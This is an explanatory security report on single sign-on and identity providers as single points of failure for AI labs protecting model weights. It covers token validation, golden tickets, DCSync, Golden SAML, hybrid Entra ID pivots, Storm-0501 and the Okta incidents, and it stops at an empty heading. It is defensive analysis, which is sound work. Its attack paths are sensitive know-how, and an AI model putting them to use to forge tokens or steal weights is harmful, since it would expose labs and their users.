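# Identity providers and single sign-on as single points of failure for AI labs

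## How single sign-on works and what an attacker can steal from it

An identity provider checks who a user or program is and issues signed statements that other systems accept. Most large organizations run their own or rent one from a company such as Microsoft, Okta or Google, so that an employee can sign in once and then open dozens of applications without entering another password. This arrangement is called single sign-on (SSO). An application that accepts the provider's statements instead of checking passwords itself is called a relying party. Single sign-on was used on company networks well before it was used for web applications. Alaca and van Oorschot (2018), in *Comparative Analysis and Framework Evaluating Web Single Sign-On Systems*, point to Kerberos, an older protocol that gives users access to the services of an internal network with one set of credentials.

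Many systems accept the provider's statements, so anyone who controls the provider, or steals what it issues, can enter all of them. At a frontier AI company, these systems may include the ones that hold model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, and the company cannot take it back.

Our example is Larkfield, an invented AI lab with email, a code repository, a cloud account where it trains models, and a weight store. All four are relying parties of a single identity provider. Ines, a research engineer, can open the first three but has no permission on the weight store, which a dozen of her colleagues can read. An outside code-review tool has standing permission to read the repository. Larkfield's weight environment consists of the weight store and any machine that can read the weights unencrypted.

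RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, defines five security levels that can help a lab decide how strong an attacker to plan for. A system at SL1 is likely to thwart amateurs, one at SL2 most professional but opportunistic attackers, and one at SL3 cybercrime syndicates or insiders. SL4 should hold against most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, such as state intelligence services, and SL5 against most top-priority operations by the best of those institutions.

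### One sign-in, step by step

When Ines clicks "sign in" on the code repository, the repository's server redirects her browser to the identity provider. The browser's request includes the repository's registered name, the address to return her to, the kind of information the repository needs about her, and a nonce (a random value the repository generated for this sign-in attempt only).

Ines has no session at the provider yet, so she enters her password on its page and taps a hardware security key as a second proof of identity. Requiring two or more proofs of different kinds is called multi-factor authentication. The provider sets a cookie in her browser, a small piece of data containing an unguessable session number, and redirects the browser to the repository with a short code in the address. The repository's server sends this code directly to the provider and receives a signed token,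 a piece of data that a system accepts as proof of identity or permission. The server validates the token, looks up Ines's account and sets its own cookie, and she is signed in.

*O Single Sign-Off, Where Art Thou?* (Ghasemisharif, Ramesh and colleagues, 2018) describes this exchange, the authorization code flow, as the most common one for authentication under OpenID Connect, a sign-in standard. *Privacy-Preserving Authentication* (Slamanig, 2025) describes single sign-on in five steps. The user visits the relying party, which redirects them to the identity provider. They authenticate there, the provider issues a signed token, and the token is passed to the relying party.

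The sessions that follow those five moves matter more to a thief than the moves themselves. At half past nine Ines opens her email. Her browser still holds the provider's cookie, so the provider can issue a fresh token for the mail server without showing her anything. The repository relies on its own cookie and need not contact the provider again while that cookie lasts. The US standards institute NIST covers such sessions in *Digital Identity Guidelines*, its rules for federal agencies. Temoshok, Richer and colleagues (2025) note there that the session at the relying party will in most cases far outlive the token, and that ending the session at the provider does not necessarily end the ones at relying parties.

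### What the token contains, and what each check prevents

The token that the repository received is a JSON Web Token, which has three parts. Shortened and decoded, Ines's looks like this:

```
header     { "alg": "ES256", "kid": "larkfield-key-7" }

payload    { "iss": "https://login.larkfield.example",
             "sub": "24817",
             "aud": "code-repository",
             "nonce": "7fK2c9...",
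             "auth_time": 1791363595,
             "iat": 1791363600,
             "exp": 1791363900 }

signature  q8ZtR1v...
```

The header gives the signing algorithm and the key's identifier. In the payload, `iss` is the issuer, `sub` is the subject (Ines's number at the provider), and `aud` is the audience, the relying party the provider made the token for. Times are in seconds since the start of 1970. Ines authenticated just before 09:00 UTC on 7 October 2026, and the token expires five minutes after it was issued.

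The provider signs the token with its private signing key, and the repository verifies the signature with the matching public key. This check prevents anyone without the private key from forging a token. If Ines changes `sub` to a colleague's number, for example, the signature no longer matches and the repository rejects the token.

The repository checks the issuer by comparing `iss` with the provider address it has on file. Subject numbers are unique only within one provider, so a server that accepted several providers and checked only `sub` could not tell Larkfield's user 24817 from a user with the same number at another provider. On a shared cloud identity platform, where each customer has a separate directory called a tenant, the other user may belong to another customer's tenant.

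The audience check stops other relying parties from reusing the tokens they receive. Suppose Larkfield's staff also use single sign-on for a lunch-ordering site, and an intruder takes over that site. The site receives a genuine token from every employee who signs in. If the repository did not compare `aud` with its own name, the intruder could present those tokens to the repository and read the code.

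An expiry time limits how long an attacker can use a leaked token. Temoshok and colleagues advise keeping the token valid just long enough for the relying party to process it and start a session, with some allowance for clocks that disagree. During those minutes, other checks have to prevent misuse. The nonce ties the token to the login attempt that Ines's own browser began, and a record of used tokens lets the relying party reject any token presented a second time.

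Developers do leave checks out. Alaca and van Oorschot's survey cites a scan that found at least one of five known flaws in about 20 percent of more than 1,660 sites with Facebook sign-in, and an analysis that found about 60 percent of over 600 mobile apps open to exploitation. These figures are old and cover consumer software, and a workplace product built on a well-maintained library probably does better. The more lasting weakness is that the checks compare the token's contents with stored values but don't establish that Ines signed in this morning. An attacker who holds the signing key can create a token with the right issuer, the right audience and a fresh expiry time, sign it, and pass the checks.

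### SAML, OpenID Connect and OAuth

Three standards come up repeatedly in accounts of breaches. SAML, the Security Assertion Markup Language, is the oldest. Its token, the SAML assertion, is an XML document that the user's browser usually submits to the relying party in a form. OpenID Connect does the same job with the JSON token described above. *OpenID Connect Core 1.0 incorporating errata set 2* (Sakimura, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) defines it as an identity layer on top of OAuth 2.0.

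OAuth handles permission. When Larkfield connected the code-review tool, an administrator approved a list of things the tool may do in the repository. That approval is an OAuth grant, a standing permission for one application to act on data in another. The tool received an access token, which lets it into the repository for a short time, and a refresh token, which lasts much longer and which the tool exchanges for new access tokens when the old ones expire. OAuth is designed this way so that the tool can keep working without a user present.

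Most of these tokens are bearer tokens, meaning anyone who holds one can use it without proving they are its rightful owner. Session cookies usually work the same way.

### Five things to steal

The reach of a compromise is the set of systems an attacker can enter after stealing one thing. At Larkfield, reach varies widely depending on what is stolen.

| What the attacker takes | Reach at Larkfield | Lifetime | Does multi-factor authentication stop it? |
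|---|---|---|---|
| Ines's password | Email, repository, cloud account | Until someone changes it | Yes for the password alone; a phished second factor can defeat it |
| A live session of hers | All she can open, or a single system, depending on the cookie | Until the session expires or a server ends it | No; she has already passed it |
| The code-review tool's refresh token or secret | The repository, as far as the grant extends | Until it expires or someone revokes it | No; no person signs in |
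| Administrator control of the provider | All four systems | Until the lab has found and undone every change | Only at the administrator's own sign-in |
| The signing key | All four systems, as any user | Until relying parties stop accepting the key | No; no sign-in takes place |

Multi-factor authentication is most effective against stolen passwords, but how well it works depends on the second factor. An attacker's page can relay a six-digit code to the real provider as fast as the victim types it, whereas a security key's response is valid only for the genuine site's address. An attacker with Ines's password may also gain more than the table's first row lists. Her mailbox receives password-reset links for services outside single sign-on, and the code she can read may contain access keys that engineers left there.

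A site sets a session cookie after the user has passed every login check, so an attacker who copies the cookie can skip those checks. Alaca and van Oorschot describe the usual way to steal one on the web, which is to run a malicious script inside a vulnerable page. Malware on a laptop can also steal it. The identity provider's cookie is more valuable than the repository's because an attacker can use it to get new tokens for every application Ines uses, while the repository's cookie gives access only to the repository. One remedy is to tie the session to a key that never leaves the device.

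The review tool's refresh token is stored on the supplier's servers, where Larkfield's security staff can't see it. If the tool has also registered a secret with the authorization server, a thief needs that too, but an intruder in the supplier's systems may well find both. Some software signs in as itself rather than on behalf of a user, with a service account, an API key or a certificate. To use one of these machine identities, an attacker needs only its secret. Signing people out does not reliably stop any of these attacks. A draft standard for OpenID Connect logout, discussed by Ghasemisharif and colleagues, advised that refresh tokens issued for offline use should normally remain valid after a sign-out.

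An administrator of the provider can reset passwords, enrol a new security key for somebody else, approve OAuth grants and register new applications. An attacker with these powers could pick one of the dozen people who can read the weight store and sign in as that person. The attacker could also create several ways back in, so changing the administrator's password is not enough to keep the attacker out. The lab then has to examine its whole identity plane: the directories, signing keys, administrators, devices and recovery procedures that determine who can sign in.

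Administrators' changes leave entries in the provider's log, but a thief with the signing key makes tokens on his own computer, so the provider has nothing to record. Resetting every password at Larkfield would not stop him. He can also mark a forged token to show that the user signed in with a security key, and relying parties would accept this because they get that information from the token too.

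### What one hijacked account opened in 2018

Ghasemisharif and colleagues measured how far the access from a live session extends on consumer services and how hard it is to revoke. They studied Facebook because it was the most widespread identity provider. Of the 912,206 websites they could process from a list of the million most popular, 57,555 (6.3 percent) offered some form of single sign-on, and 42,232 offered Facebook's.

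For the main experiment, the researchers created accounts on 29 websites and 66 iPhone apps that offered Facebook sign-in, used each account normally and logged out. Then, acting as the attacker, they put the session cookie from the "victim's" Facebook account into a clean browser and tried to sign in to each service without the password. (For the apps, they had to insert the cookie through a proxy.) Only two of the 95 services consistently required a fresh authentication at Facebook. The cookie gave the researchers access to the other 93, though only partial access to a few. On Uber, they could follow the account holder's trips in real time, and they once tipped the driver from the attacker's device.

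They then tried six remedies at each service: signing out of Facebook, signing out of the service, changing the Facebook password, changing the service password, withdrawing the service's permission at Facebook, and ending the active sessions at the service. Of the 95 services, 85 (89.5 percent) had no option for ending active sessions. At 71 (74.7 percent), the user could do nothing to lock the attacker out. None of the services actively told users about other devices or sessions. On 22 of the 29 websites, the attacker could also gain lasting access by replacing the account's email address and setting a password, while the real owner continued to sign in through Facebook as before.

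An attacker who hijacked an account at one identity provider could also reach sites through a second provider, because 52 percent of the identity providers examined accepted sign-ins from other providers. Among the 100,000 most popular sites, a hijacked Facebook account gave direct access to 7,287 and potentially to 226 more through a second provider.

These percentages come from personal accounts on consumer services and should not be applied to companies, because an employer can choose software that lets its administrators end sessions on command. The cause does apply to companies. Each service set its own cookie after the sign-in, and most kept accepting that cookie whatever the user did at Facebook, although seven logged the user out when the Facebook password was reset. *Towards Automated Auditing for Account and Session Management Flaws in Single Sign-On*, a larger, automated audit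 by Ghasemisharif, Kanich and Polakis, found no sign of improvement. Fewer than 2 percent of Facebook's relying parties reacted correctly when a user revoked access, and 67 percent still accepted the old session ten days later.

### One provider or several

Despite these risks, a lab has good reasons to centralize sign-in. Without single sign-on, Larkfield's four systems and the forty lesser ones around them would each keep passwords, and people often choose weak passwords and reuse them elsewhere, a well-documented problem that Slamanig notes. With one provider, the lab can require security keys everywhere by setting the requirement once. It also has a single log in which a sign-in from an unexpected country stands out. When Ines resigns, somebody disables one account instead of finding forty. Temoshok and colleagues list centralized account management as a reason to use these protocols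 even within a single organization. Ghasemisharif, Kanich and Polakis add that a relying party gains the security staff and expertise of a large provider, which few application developers could match, though they call the result a "well-fortified but imperfect single point of failure".

Alpár, Hoepman and Siljee devoted a section of *The Identity Crisis* (2011) to the identity provider as a single point of failure. They worried about privacy, since the provider stores so much about its users, but thought impersonation was possibly a more serious risk. In most systems, the provider has everything it needs to sign in to a relying party as any registered user. A dishonest employee of the provider or an intruder in its servers could do the same, and the relying party could not distinguish the impostor from the real person. The harm grows with every service that joins. They also expected more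 phishing as such systems spread, because most gave users no way to authenticate the provider or the relying party. Where sign-in worked by redirects, a malicious site could send its visitors to a fake copy of the provider's page.

The privacy complaint is much weaker in a workplace, since the employer runs the accounts anyway, but the point about impersonation still applies in full. A provider that can sign Ines in to the repository can use the same technical means to sign an intruder in as Ines.

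They advised individuals to spread identity information over several providers. They thought that one provider for personal use, one for work and one for each bank was workable but arbitrary, and they knew of no model that would settle the right number. For a lab, a second provider adds little if the same administrators run it from the same laptops, because an attacker who takes a laptop then has both. A second provider also adds a second list of leavers to maintain. The case for one provider seems to me obvious for email and ordinary business software, but it weakens as the value of a single relying party rises.

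Alpár and colleagues also wanted a technical fix in which the user controls part of what is needed to sign in, so that the provider cannot sign in alone. The NIST guidelines now include something similar. At FAL3, the highest of their three levels for this kind of sign-in, the relying party checks the provider's token and then makes the user prove control of an authenticator, such as a security key, that the relying party can verify itself. Temoshok and colleagues present this as protection against a compromised provider. A relying party can require it for only some actions. For example, a dam's system might let users view its status with an ordinary sign-in but require a stronger one to change the flow of water.

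At Larkfield, a forged token for one of the dozen people who can read the weight store would then no longer open it, provided that the store keeps its own record of their security keys and the provider's administrators cannot edit that record. Larkfield would also need a small second enrolment system. Someone has to hand over each key, preferably in person after checking the recipient's identity, replace lost keys, and collect keys from people who leave.

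## Forged tickets and SAML tokens in Active Directory and hybrid Entra ID, 2014–2026

Active Directory is Microsoft's directory and sign-in system for company networks. It groups an organization's accounts and computers into a domain, where servers called domain controllers check passwords and issue the proof of identity that other machines accept. A domain controller is therefore an identity provider, though an older kind than those that sign people in to websites. Many companies also connect their domain to Entra ID, Microsoft's cloud identity platform, so that staff can use one account in both places, a setup Microsoft calls hybrid. An intruder who controls the domain can often use this connection to get into the company's cloud systems.

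*Total Identity Compromise*, a post on a Microsoft security blog (matthewzorich, 2023), reports that Microsoft's incident responders find Active Directory in almost every environment they are called to, and that in most of these cases the intruders have taken full control of it. Organizations that call in incident responders are a poor sample of companies in general, but intrusions on Windows networks evidently tend to spread well beyond the first account.

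### How a Windows network signs a user in

Larkfield runs such a domain for its office computers and file servers, and uses an Entra ID tenant as its cloud identity provider. When Ines logs on and opens a file server, the machines use the Kerberos protocol in four steps.

1. Her workstation turns her password into a secret key by hashing it, which means running it through a one-way function. It encrypts the current time with this key and sends the result to a domain controller.
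2. The domain controller has the same key on file. If the time decrypts correctly, it sends back a ticket-granting ticket, which contains her name, her groups and an expiry time.
3. The workstation returns this ticket to a domain controller with a request for the file server, and receives a service ticket.
4. The file server decrypts the service ticket with its own key, reads her groups and decides which folders she may open.

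The domain controller encrypts every ticket-granting ticket with the key of krbtgt, an account that exists only for this purpose and that nobody logs on to. Duckwall and Delpy point out in *Abusing Kerberos* (2014) that domain controllers keep no record of the tickets they issue. In the third step, the controller identifies Ines by decrypting her ticket, and if the ticket decrypts with the krbtgt key, the controller accepts whatever it contains. The file server does not contact the controller.

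### Golden tickets

Anyone with a copy of the krbtgt key can forge a ticket-granting ticket for any user, with any group memberships. Mimikatz, a public security-testing tool, has had this feature since January 2014 under the name "golden ticket". The forger doesn't need to know a password, because in Microsoft's version of Kerberos the password hash stored in the directory can itself serve as the key.

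*Kerberos Golden Ticket Protection* (Soria-Machado, Abolins and colleagues, 2014), a paper from the EU institutions' computer emergency team, explains that an attacker can forge a golden ticket on a computer that is not connected to the network. He can then use it from any workstation he has broken into, without administrator rights there. Changing the impersonated user's password does not invalidate the ticket. The domain's limit on ticket lifetimes does not restrict it either, because the domain controller reads the lifetime from the ticket, and Mimikatz sets it to ten years by default.

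Duckwall and Delpy found that the controller also took account restrictions, such as permitted logon hours, from the ticket, so these failed too. Microsoft had added a check for disabled accounts, but the controller applied it only to tickets more than 20 minutes old, and a forger can avoid it by making a new ticket. Even tickets for users who did not exist worked during those 20 minutes. Requiring Ines to use a smart card doesn't stop the forger, who skips the logon at which she would have used it.

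The key can also stay valid for years. Duckwall and Delpy often found live networks where nobody had changed the krbtgt password for five years or more, and on one it dated from April 2005. An organization may therefore clean every infected computer, reset its administrators' passwords and still be open to the same intruder. Soria-Machado and colleagues warn that the intruder would then need only one successful phishing email to an ordinary employee to regain full control.

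In 2014, Duckwall and Delpy advised against changing the krbtgt password by hand because Microsoft had published no instructions and a mistake could disrupt the whole network. Microsoft released scripts to do it the following year. *Detecting and Mitigating Active Directory Compromises* (2024), by the Australian Signals Directorate and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, now recommends changing the password every 12 months. Each change takes two resets because domain controllers also keep the previous password.

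Defenders can look for forged tickets by checking for a missing log entry. A normal sign-in produces one entry when the workstation requests a ticket-granting ticket and another when it requests a service ticket. A forger makes the first ticket himself, so only the second entry appears. Until an update in January 2016, Mimikatz also left an odd value in the domain field. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a careful intruder will make his tickets resemble genuine ones as closely as possible, so an absence of alerts is weak evidence that nobody holds the key.

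### How replication exposes the same secrets

An intruder can get the krbtgt key without breaking into a domain controller. A domain usually has several controllers, which send each other every change to the directory, including password hashes. The right to request this data is an ordinary directory permission. An intruder who takes over any account with that permission can pose as another controller and request every hash in the domain, or only the one for krbtgt. Security practitioners call this DCSync.

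By default, members of three administrator groups have permission to request replication. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends keeping those groups small and reviewing them every year, but says nobody can eliminate the risk because the domain needs replication to work. A replication request from anything other than a domain controller is a good warning sign, though sophisticated intruders may be able to disguise the requester's name.

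Each domain controller also stores the directory database as a file, and backups contain copies of it. A backup on a poorly protected file share is as valuable to a thief as the controller. A thief can often use the password hashes of other accounts immediately, because NTLM, an older Windows protocol that many networks still run, accepts a hash as proof of identity without the password, however long the password is.

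### Golden SAML and the SolarWinds campaign

Kerberos tickets work inside the network. To let domain users into outside applications, many organizations installed Active Directory Federation Services (AD FS), a Microsoft server that signs SAML assertions. In this arrangement, called federation, the cloud application or Entra ID itself accepts assertions from the company's own server. The private key of the AD FS token-signing certificate is therefore as powerful in the cloud as the krbtgt key is on the network.

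*Golden SAML* (Reiner, 2017), written for the security company CyberArk, describes how an attacker with the server's signing key can forge an assertion for any user, with any privileges, at every application that accepts the server's assertions. Some applications accept a forged assertion even for a user who does not exist.

The AD FS server stores its signing certificate encrypted, but the decryption key is in Active Directory. Domain administrators normally have access to both, so whoever controls the domain can take the signing key. Depending on its settings, Entra ID accepts or ignores a forged assertion's claim that the user completed multi-factor authentication. An organization can configure Entra ID to require its own second factor regardless of that claim, which greatly limits what an attacker can do with a stolen signing key.

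Golden SAML became widely known through the SolarWinds campaign. Intruders put malicious code into Orion, a SolarWinds network management product used by thousands of organizations, including parts of the US government. The code gave them a foothold in customers' networks, from which they got into the customers' cloud services. The Australian Signals Directorate confirms that the intruders used Golden SAML and adds that the technique has featured in many compromises since. The agency dates the attack to 2019, while most accounts date it to 2020.

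The Australian Signals Directorate recommends comparing AD FS logs with cloud sign-in logs to find forged assertions. AD FS writes an entry when it issues a token, so a cloud sign-in with no matching entry may mean that somebody signed the assertion elsewhere. Defenders may also detect the intruder earlier, because exporting the private key can leave an entry on the AD FS server. Neither method is certain, because an intruder with enough privileges can avoid the usual checks by setting up another AD FS server that the organization's systems accept.

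After SolarWinds, the US cybersecurity agency CISA encouraged hybrid organizations to move SAML sign-in to a cloud provider such as Entra ID. In principle, this puts the signing key out of a domain administrator's reach. But Tomer Nahum and Eric Woodruff of the security company Semperis later described a variant, Silver SAML, that can succeed even where an organization has applied the defences against Golden SAML. According to a news report carried by Vulners, the attacker sends forged assertions to applications, such as Salesforce, that accept Entra ID as their identity provider. A company that retires AD FS still has to protect any signing keys that exist outside the cloud provider.

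### Four bridges from the domain to the cloud

Federation is only one of the connections in a hybrid deployment. In *Advanced Active Directory to Entra ID lateral movement techniques*, Mollema (2025) examines how far an attacker with full control of the domain can get in the cloud. This depends largely on the type of account. Synced accounts exist in the domain and have a copy in Entra ID, while cloud-only accounts exist only in Entra ID. An attacker with an AD FS signing key can impersonate any synced account in the tenant, but not a cloud-only one.

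An attacker can use a signing key stolen from one federated domain to forge tokens for users in the tenant's other domains. Suppose Larkfield buys a small company that has its own federation server and syncs the company's neglected domain to the same tenant. An attacker who steals that server's signing key can then forge tokens for Larkfield's staff too.

**Directory synchronization.** A server running Entra Connect copies accounts and, in the most common configuration, their password hashes from the domain to the tenant. It uses one account in the domain, which has the replication rights described above, and another in Entra ID. An intruder with administrator rights on that server can extract the credentials of both, as the Australian Signals Directorate explains. The intruder can then take control of the domain by using the first account to replicate password hashes, and of the tenant by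 using the second to set passwords.

Microsoft has reduced the powers of the synchronization service's cloud account over several years. Mollema recalls in *One Token to rule them all* that the service once ran as a Global Administrator, the role that controls the whole tenant. It later had its own role, which let it edit the rules that decide which sign-ins Entra ID accepts until Microsoft blocked this in 2023. It could also add a new key for seamless sign-on, and Mollema found no record of this change in the audit logs. In August 2024, Microsoft removed the permissions behind these methods. Tenable's *Despite recent security hardening, Entra ID synchronization feature remains open for abuse* maintains that the role still carries risk. The service must still update passwords to do its job.

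Some organizations use pass-through authentication to keep password hashes out of the cloud. Entra ID forwards each password to a server on the company's network, which checks it against the domain and reports the result. An intruder who controls that server can record passwords as people sign in or report success for any user, whatever the password, so a compromise of the network can extend to the cloud tenant.

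**Seamless sign-on** lets a domain computer sign its user in to Entra ID with a Kerberos service ticket instead of a password. The domain and the tenant share a secret key for these tickets, and an attacker who copies it from the domain can forge a ticket for any synced user. Compromising the domain therefore gives the attacker some control over the tenant, though less than with AD FS. As Mollema notes, the ticket replaces only the password, so a requirement for a second factor still applies.

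**Hybrid Exchange.** A company may keep some mailboxes on its own Exchange server and others in Microsoft's cloud service, Exchange Online. Until 2025, the company's server could hold a certificate that let it sign in to the tenant as Exchange Online itself. Mollema found that he could use this identity's wide powers to change a domain's federation settings, including the certificate that Entra ID accepts for assertions. He could then forge assertions, as in Golden SAML, without stealing a signing key. He could also obtain actor tokens, internal Microsoft tokens that allow one service to act as any user.

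Microsoft announced a separate identity for the company's mail server in April 2025, and on 7 August CISA issued an emergency directive that prompted organizations to migrate. Mollema reports in his later slides that the separation is now mandatory and that Exchange Online and SharePoint Online no longer accept actor tokens. These changes have considerably restricted the widest of the four bridges. But his work began with a review of one company's mail setup, and until 2025 few administrators probably knew that their mail server could reconfigure sign-in for the whole tenant.

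### Storm-0501

Criminals have exploited the connections between Active Directory and Entra ID for profit. A group that Microsoft calls Storm-0501 attacked US school districts with ransomware in 2021 and later moved on to hospitals and cloud services. Petri's *Ransomware Group Uses Stolen Microsoft Entra ID Credentials to Breach Hybrid Cloud* quotes Microsoft's researchers as saying that in 2024 the group located Entra Connect servers and extracted the synchronization accounts' passwords.

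Microsoft's *Storm-0501's evolving techniques lead to cloud-based ransomware* (2025) describes a later attack on a large enterprise with several subsidiaries, each with its own domain. Storm-0501 already had administrator control of one domain. It used replication to collect password hashes and took over an Entra Connect server that lacked Microsoft's monitoring software. It then tried to sign in to the cloud as several privileged users, but multi-factor authentication and the tenant's access rules stopped every attempt.

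The group then moved through the connected domains until it reached a second Entra Connect server, linked to a different tenant. There it found a synced non-human account that held the Global Administrator role and had no second factor registered. The intruders reset the account's password in the domain, and the synchronization service copied the new password to the cloud. When they signed in, Entra ID prompted them to register a second factor, and they registered their own. The management portal accepted only computers joined to both the domain and Entra ID, so they tried one machine after another until they found a server that qualified.

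Accounts of this step conflict. Dark Reading's *Sloppy Entra ID Credentials Attract Hybrid Cloud Ransomware* reported that Microsoft said in 2024 that synchronization was unavailable for administrative accounts, so an intruder could move from the on-premises directory to the cloud only if an administrator's password had been reused in both or left where the intruder could find it. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance of the same month warned that the synchronization account could set a Global Administrator's password. The 2025 attack confirms that warning for at least one real configuration, and an organization would be unwise to rely on Microsoft's statement.

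As Global Administrator, the group registered a federated domain under its own control, which let it forge SAML assertions for almost any user in the tenant. It gave itself ownership of all the company's Azure subscriptions, opened storage accounts to the internet, copied the data out and began deleting the originals and backups. Deletion locks and rules against altering stored data at first hindered the deletion, but the group removed many of them. It sent the ransom demand over Microsoft Teams from a compromised user's account.

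For a lab, the copying matters more than the deletion, because if the storage had held readable model weights, the thieves would have had them before anyone received a ransom note. Storm-0501 is a criminal group that picks its targets opportunistically, and in RAND's scheme a lab at SL3 should be able to stop such groups.

### The same intrusion at Larkfield, with two arrangements

Suppose Larkfield syncs its office domain to its Entra ID tenant, signs staff in through AD FS, and once made a synced service account a Global Administrator to get a script to run. Its weight store accepts tokens from the tenant. An intruder then gains control of one domain controller.

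The attacker now has a full copy of the directory, including the krbtgt key. He uses that key to forge a golden ticket for a domain administrator, logs in to the AD FS server and takes its signing key. With the signing key, he forges a SAML assertion for one of the dozen colleagues of Ines who can read the weights, and includes a claim that the colleague signed in with a security key. Entra ID accepts the assertion and issues a token, which gives him access to the weight store. If Larkfield has configured Entra ID to require its own second factor, the forged assertion is not enough, and he uses the service account instead, as Storm-0501 did.

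In the second arrangement, Larkfield has retired AD FS, pass-through authentication, seamless sign-on and its Exchange server. It still syncs staff accounts and password hashes. Its administrators have cloud-only accounts with security keys already registered, and they work on computers outside the domain.

| What the intruder tries from the domain controller | AD FS and a synced administrator | Cloud-only administrators, no federation |
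|---|---|---|
| Forge an assertion for a weight-store reader | Opens the weight store if Entra ID accepts the second-factor claim | Fails; Larkfield has no AD FS key to steal |
| Reset an administrator's password | Gives him the tenant if the account has no second factor | Fails; no cloud administrator has an account in the domain |
| Reset a reader's password | Gives him the password, but not the second factor | The same |
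| Take over a reader's office computer | Gives him a live session to the weight store | The same |

The change is well worth making because he can no longer take over the tenant directly. The bottom row is still a problem, because a domain administrator can run software on computers that belong to the domain. He can wait until a reader signs in with her security key and then use her session. Larkfield can close this path by giving the dozen readers separate cloud-only accounts for the weight store, and computers outside the domain to use them on. It would then have to buy a second set of laptops, at least for those staff.

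A cloud-only account also needs protection from the synchronization service. The service can match a new domain account with an existing cloud account that has the same address, and then treat the cloud account as synced. An intruder could create a matching domain account and set its password. Microsoft blocked this for current Global Administrators, but in 2025 Mollema reported that it still worked against people who are eligible for the role and activate it only when needed. Larkfield should turn off the matching features after the first synchronization, as the Australian Signals Directorate also advises.

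### What the 2024 guidance leaves exposed

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe 17 techniques for attacking Active Directory. They mainly recommend dividing accounts and computers into tiers. Tier 0 contains everything that can control the domain, including the domain controllers, the AD FS and Entra Connect servers, the certificate authority and the backup servers. Only Tier 0 accounts may manage these machines, and their owners must never use those accounts to log on to an ordinary workstation, where malware could capture the credentials. The agencies also recommend not syncing privileged accounts to Entra ID, requiring multi-factor authentication for every privileged user there, and replacing AD FS certificates every year.

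A lab that did all of this would be much harder to attack, and intruders would have to use methods that are easier to detect. It would still have a krbtgt key and accounts with replication rights, and its synced staff accounts would still depend on the domain. Every ordinary user could still read much of the directory and search it for mistakes, which the agencies cite as one reason Active Directory is so hard to defend.

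Separate domains are less isolated than their name suggests. Suppose Larkfield put its weight servers in a second domain, with a one-way trust that let that domain's users into the office domain but not the reverse. The two domains would share a secret for this trust, and an intruder on an office domain controller could use it to authenticate to the weight domain. According to the guidance, domains "do not act as security boundaries", so a lab that wants a boundary has to do without the trust.

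Administrators whose accounts are moved to the cloud can still be deceived. By May 2026, Microsoft had described a group it calls Storm-2949, which appears to have started self-service password resets for chosen employees and then persuaded them to approve the authentication prompts that followed. The attack did not involve a domain controller. A security key would stop attackers from exploiting these prompts, provided the reset procedure doesn't accept a weaker method instead.

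## Attacks on Okta and its customers' administrators, 2022–2026

Okta is an American company that runs identity providers in the cloud for more than 18,000 organizations, each with its own tenant. Okta holds the keys that sign its customers' tokens, so an intruder in a customer's network can't copy those keys as he could copy the key of an AD FS server. Attackers have instead targeted Okta's support staff and customers' administrators and help desks, who can change a tenant or help others sign in. More recently, they have also targeted ordinary employees.

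### The support contractor's laptop, January 2022

Late on 20 January 2022, Okta's security team received an alert that somebody in an unfamiliar location had added a password to a support engineer's Okta account. The engineer, who worked for a contractor called Sitel, did not accept the authentication prompt that followed. Okta suspended the account 70 minutes after the alert and told Sitel, which hired forensic investigators.

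Okta told its customers nothing for two months. On 22 March, LAPSUS$, a hacking group that specialized in deceiving employees, published screenshots from the engineer's computer. Okta's chief security officer wrote that nobody had breached the Okta service and that the company had detected an "unsuccessful attempt" on the account, but also that an attacker had had access to the engineer's laptop for five days (Bradbury, 2022, *Official Okta Statement on LAPSUS$ Claims*). Both could be true because the attacker did not need to take over the account. Okta (2022) explained the next day that he had remote control of a machine that was already signed in.

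Support engineers worked on customers' tenants through an internal tool called SuperUser. It let them start a password or second-factor reset for a customer's user but not choose the new password, so an attacker would also have needed access to the user's mailbox. Okta counted every tenant that any Sitel engineer had opened during the five days and concluded that at most 366 customers, about 2.5 percent of the total, were affected. In April, after a second forensic investigation, Okta reduced the number to two. The intruder had controlled one workstation for 25 minutes and had not managed to reset anything or change any settings.

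The damage was therefore much smaller than Okta had feared, but the delay was still a failure. Sitel owned and managed the laptop, and Okta did not receive the full investigation report until hours after the screenshots appeared. Okta conceded in *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding the January 2022 Compromise* (2022) that it "made an error" in not notifying customers in January and should have pressed Sitel harder for information. It ended its contract with Sitel and said it would manage the devices of outside support staff itself.

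### Help-desk resets and a second identity provider

In the summer of 2023, callers persuaded the IT help desks of several American companies to reset every authentication factor on an administrator's Okta account. TechTarget's Arielle Waldman reported that Okta described the caller's accent as North American, "confident and clearly spoken".

Okta's *Cross-Tenant Impersonation* (2023) describes the attacks. The attackers apparently either had the administrators' passwords before they called or could manipulate the Active Directory sign-in that some tenants rely on. After the reset, they could sign in as a Super Administrator, the role that controls the whole tenant. They raised the privileges of other accounts, reset other administrators' authenticators and sometimes removed the requirement for a second factor.

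They also added an identity provider of their own. Okta's inbound federation feature lets one provider accept sign-ins from another. A company that buys another can use it to give the new staff access to its applications without first merging the two directories.

Suppose Larkfield rented its provider from Okta instead of Microsoft, and a caller took over an administrator's account. He sets up a separate provider, configures Larkfield's tenant to accept sign-ins from it, and creates a user there with the same username as one of the dozen people who can read the weight store. He then signs in as that user with a password he chose. Larkfield's tenant receives a statement that the user has authenticated, matches the username to the real reader, and issues a genuine token for the weight store, with the correct issuer, audience and signature. The attacker never uses the reader's own password or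 security key, so replacing them doesn't keep him out. Storm-0501 later gained the same ability to sign in as other users in Entra ID by registering a federated domain.

KrebsOnSecurity (2023) reports that the attackers who hacked the casino companies Caesars and MGM Resorts that year had also persuaded employees to reset Okta administrators' authentication factors. *Okta cross-tenant impersonation* (Matthews, 2023) links the addition of an identity provider to the ransomware attack on MGM.

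Okta advised help desks to verify callers visually and, as Waldman reports, to get a line manager's approval before a reset. It also recommended giving help-desk staff a role that excludes highly privileged accounts. This last measure is the strongest, because staff who lack permission to reset an administrator's factors can't be persuaded to do it. The company then needs a few other people who can, and a way to reach them when an administrator loses a key at the weekend. Okta recommended alerts whenever anyone adds or changes an identity provider. A company that doesn't use inbound federation can treat any sign-in through another provider as suspicious.

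### The support-system breach of autumn 2023

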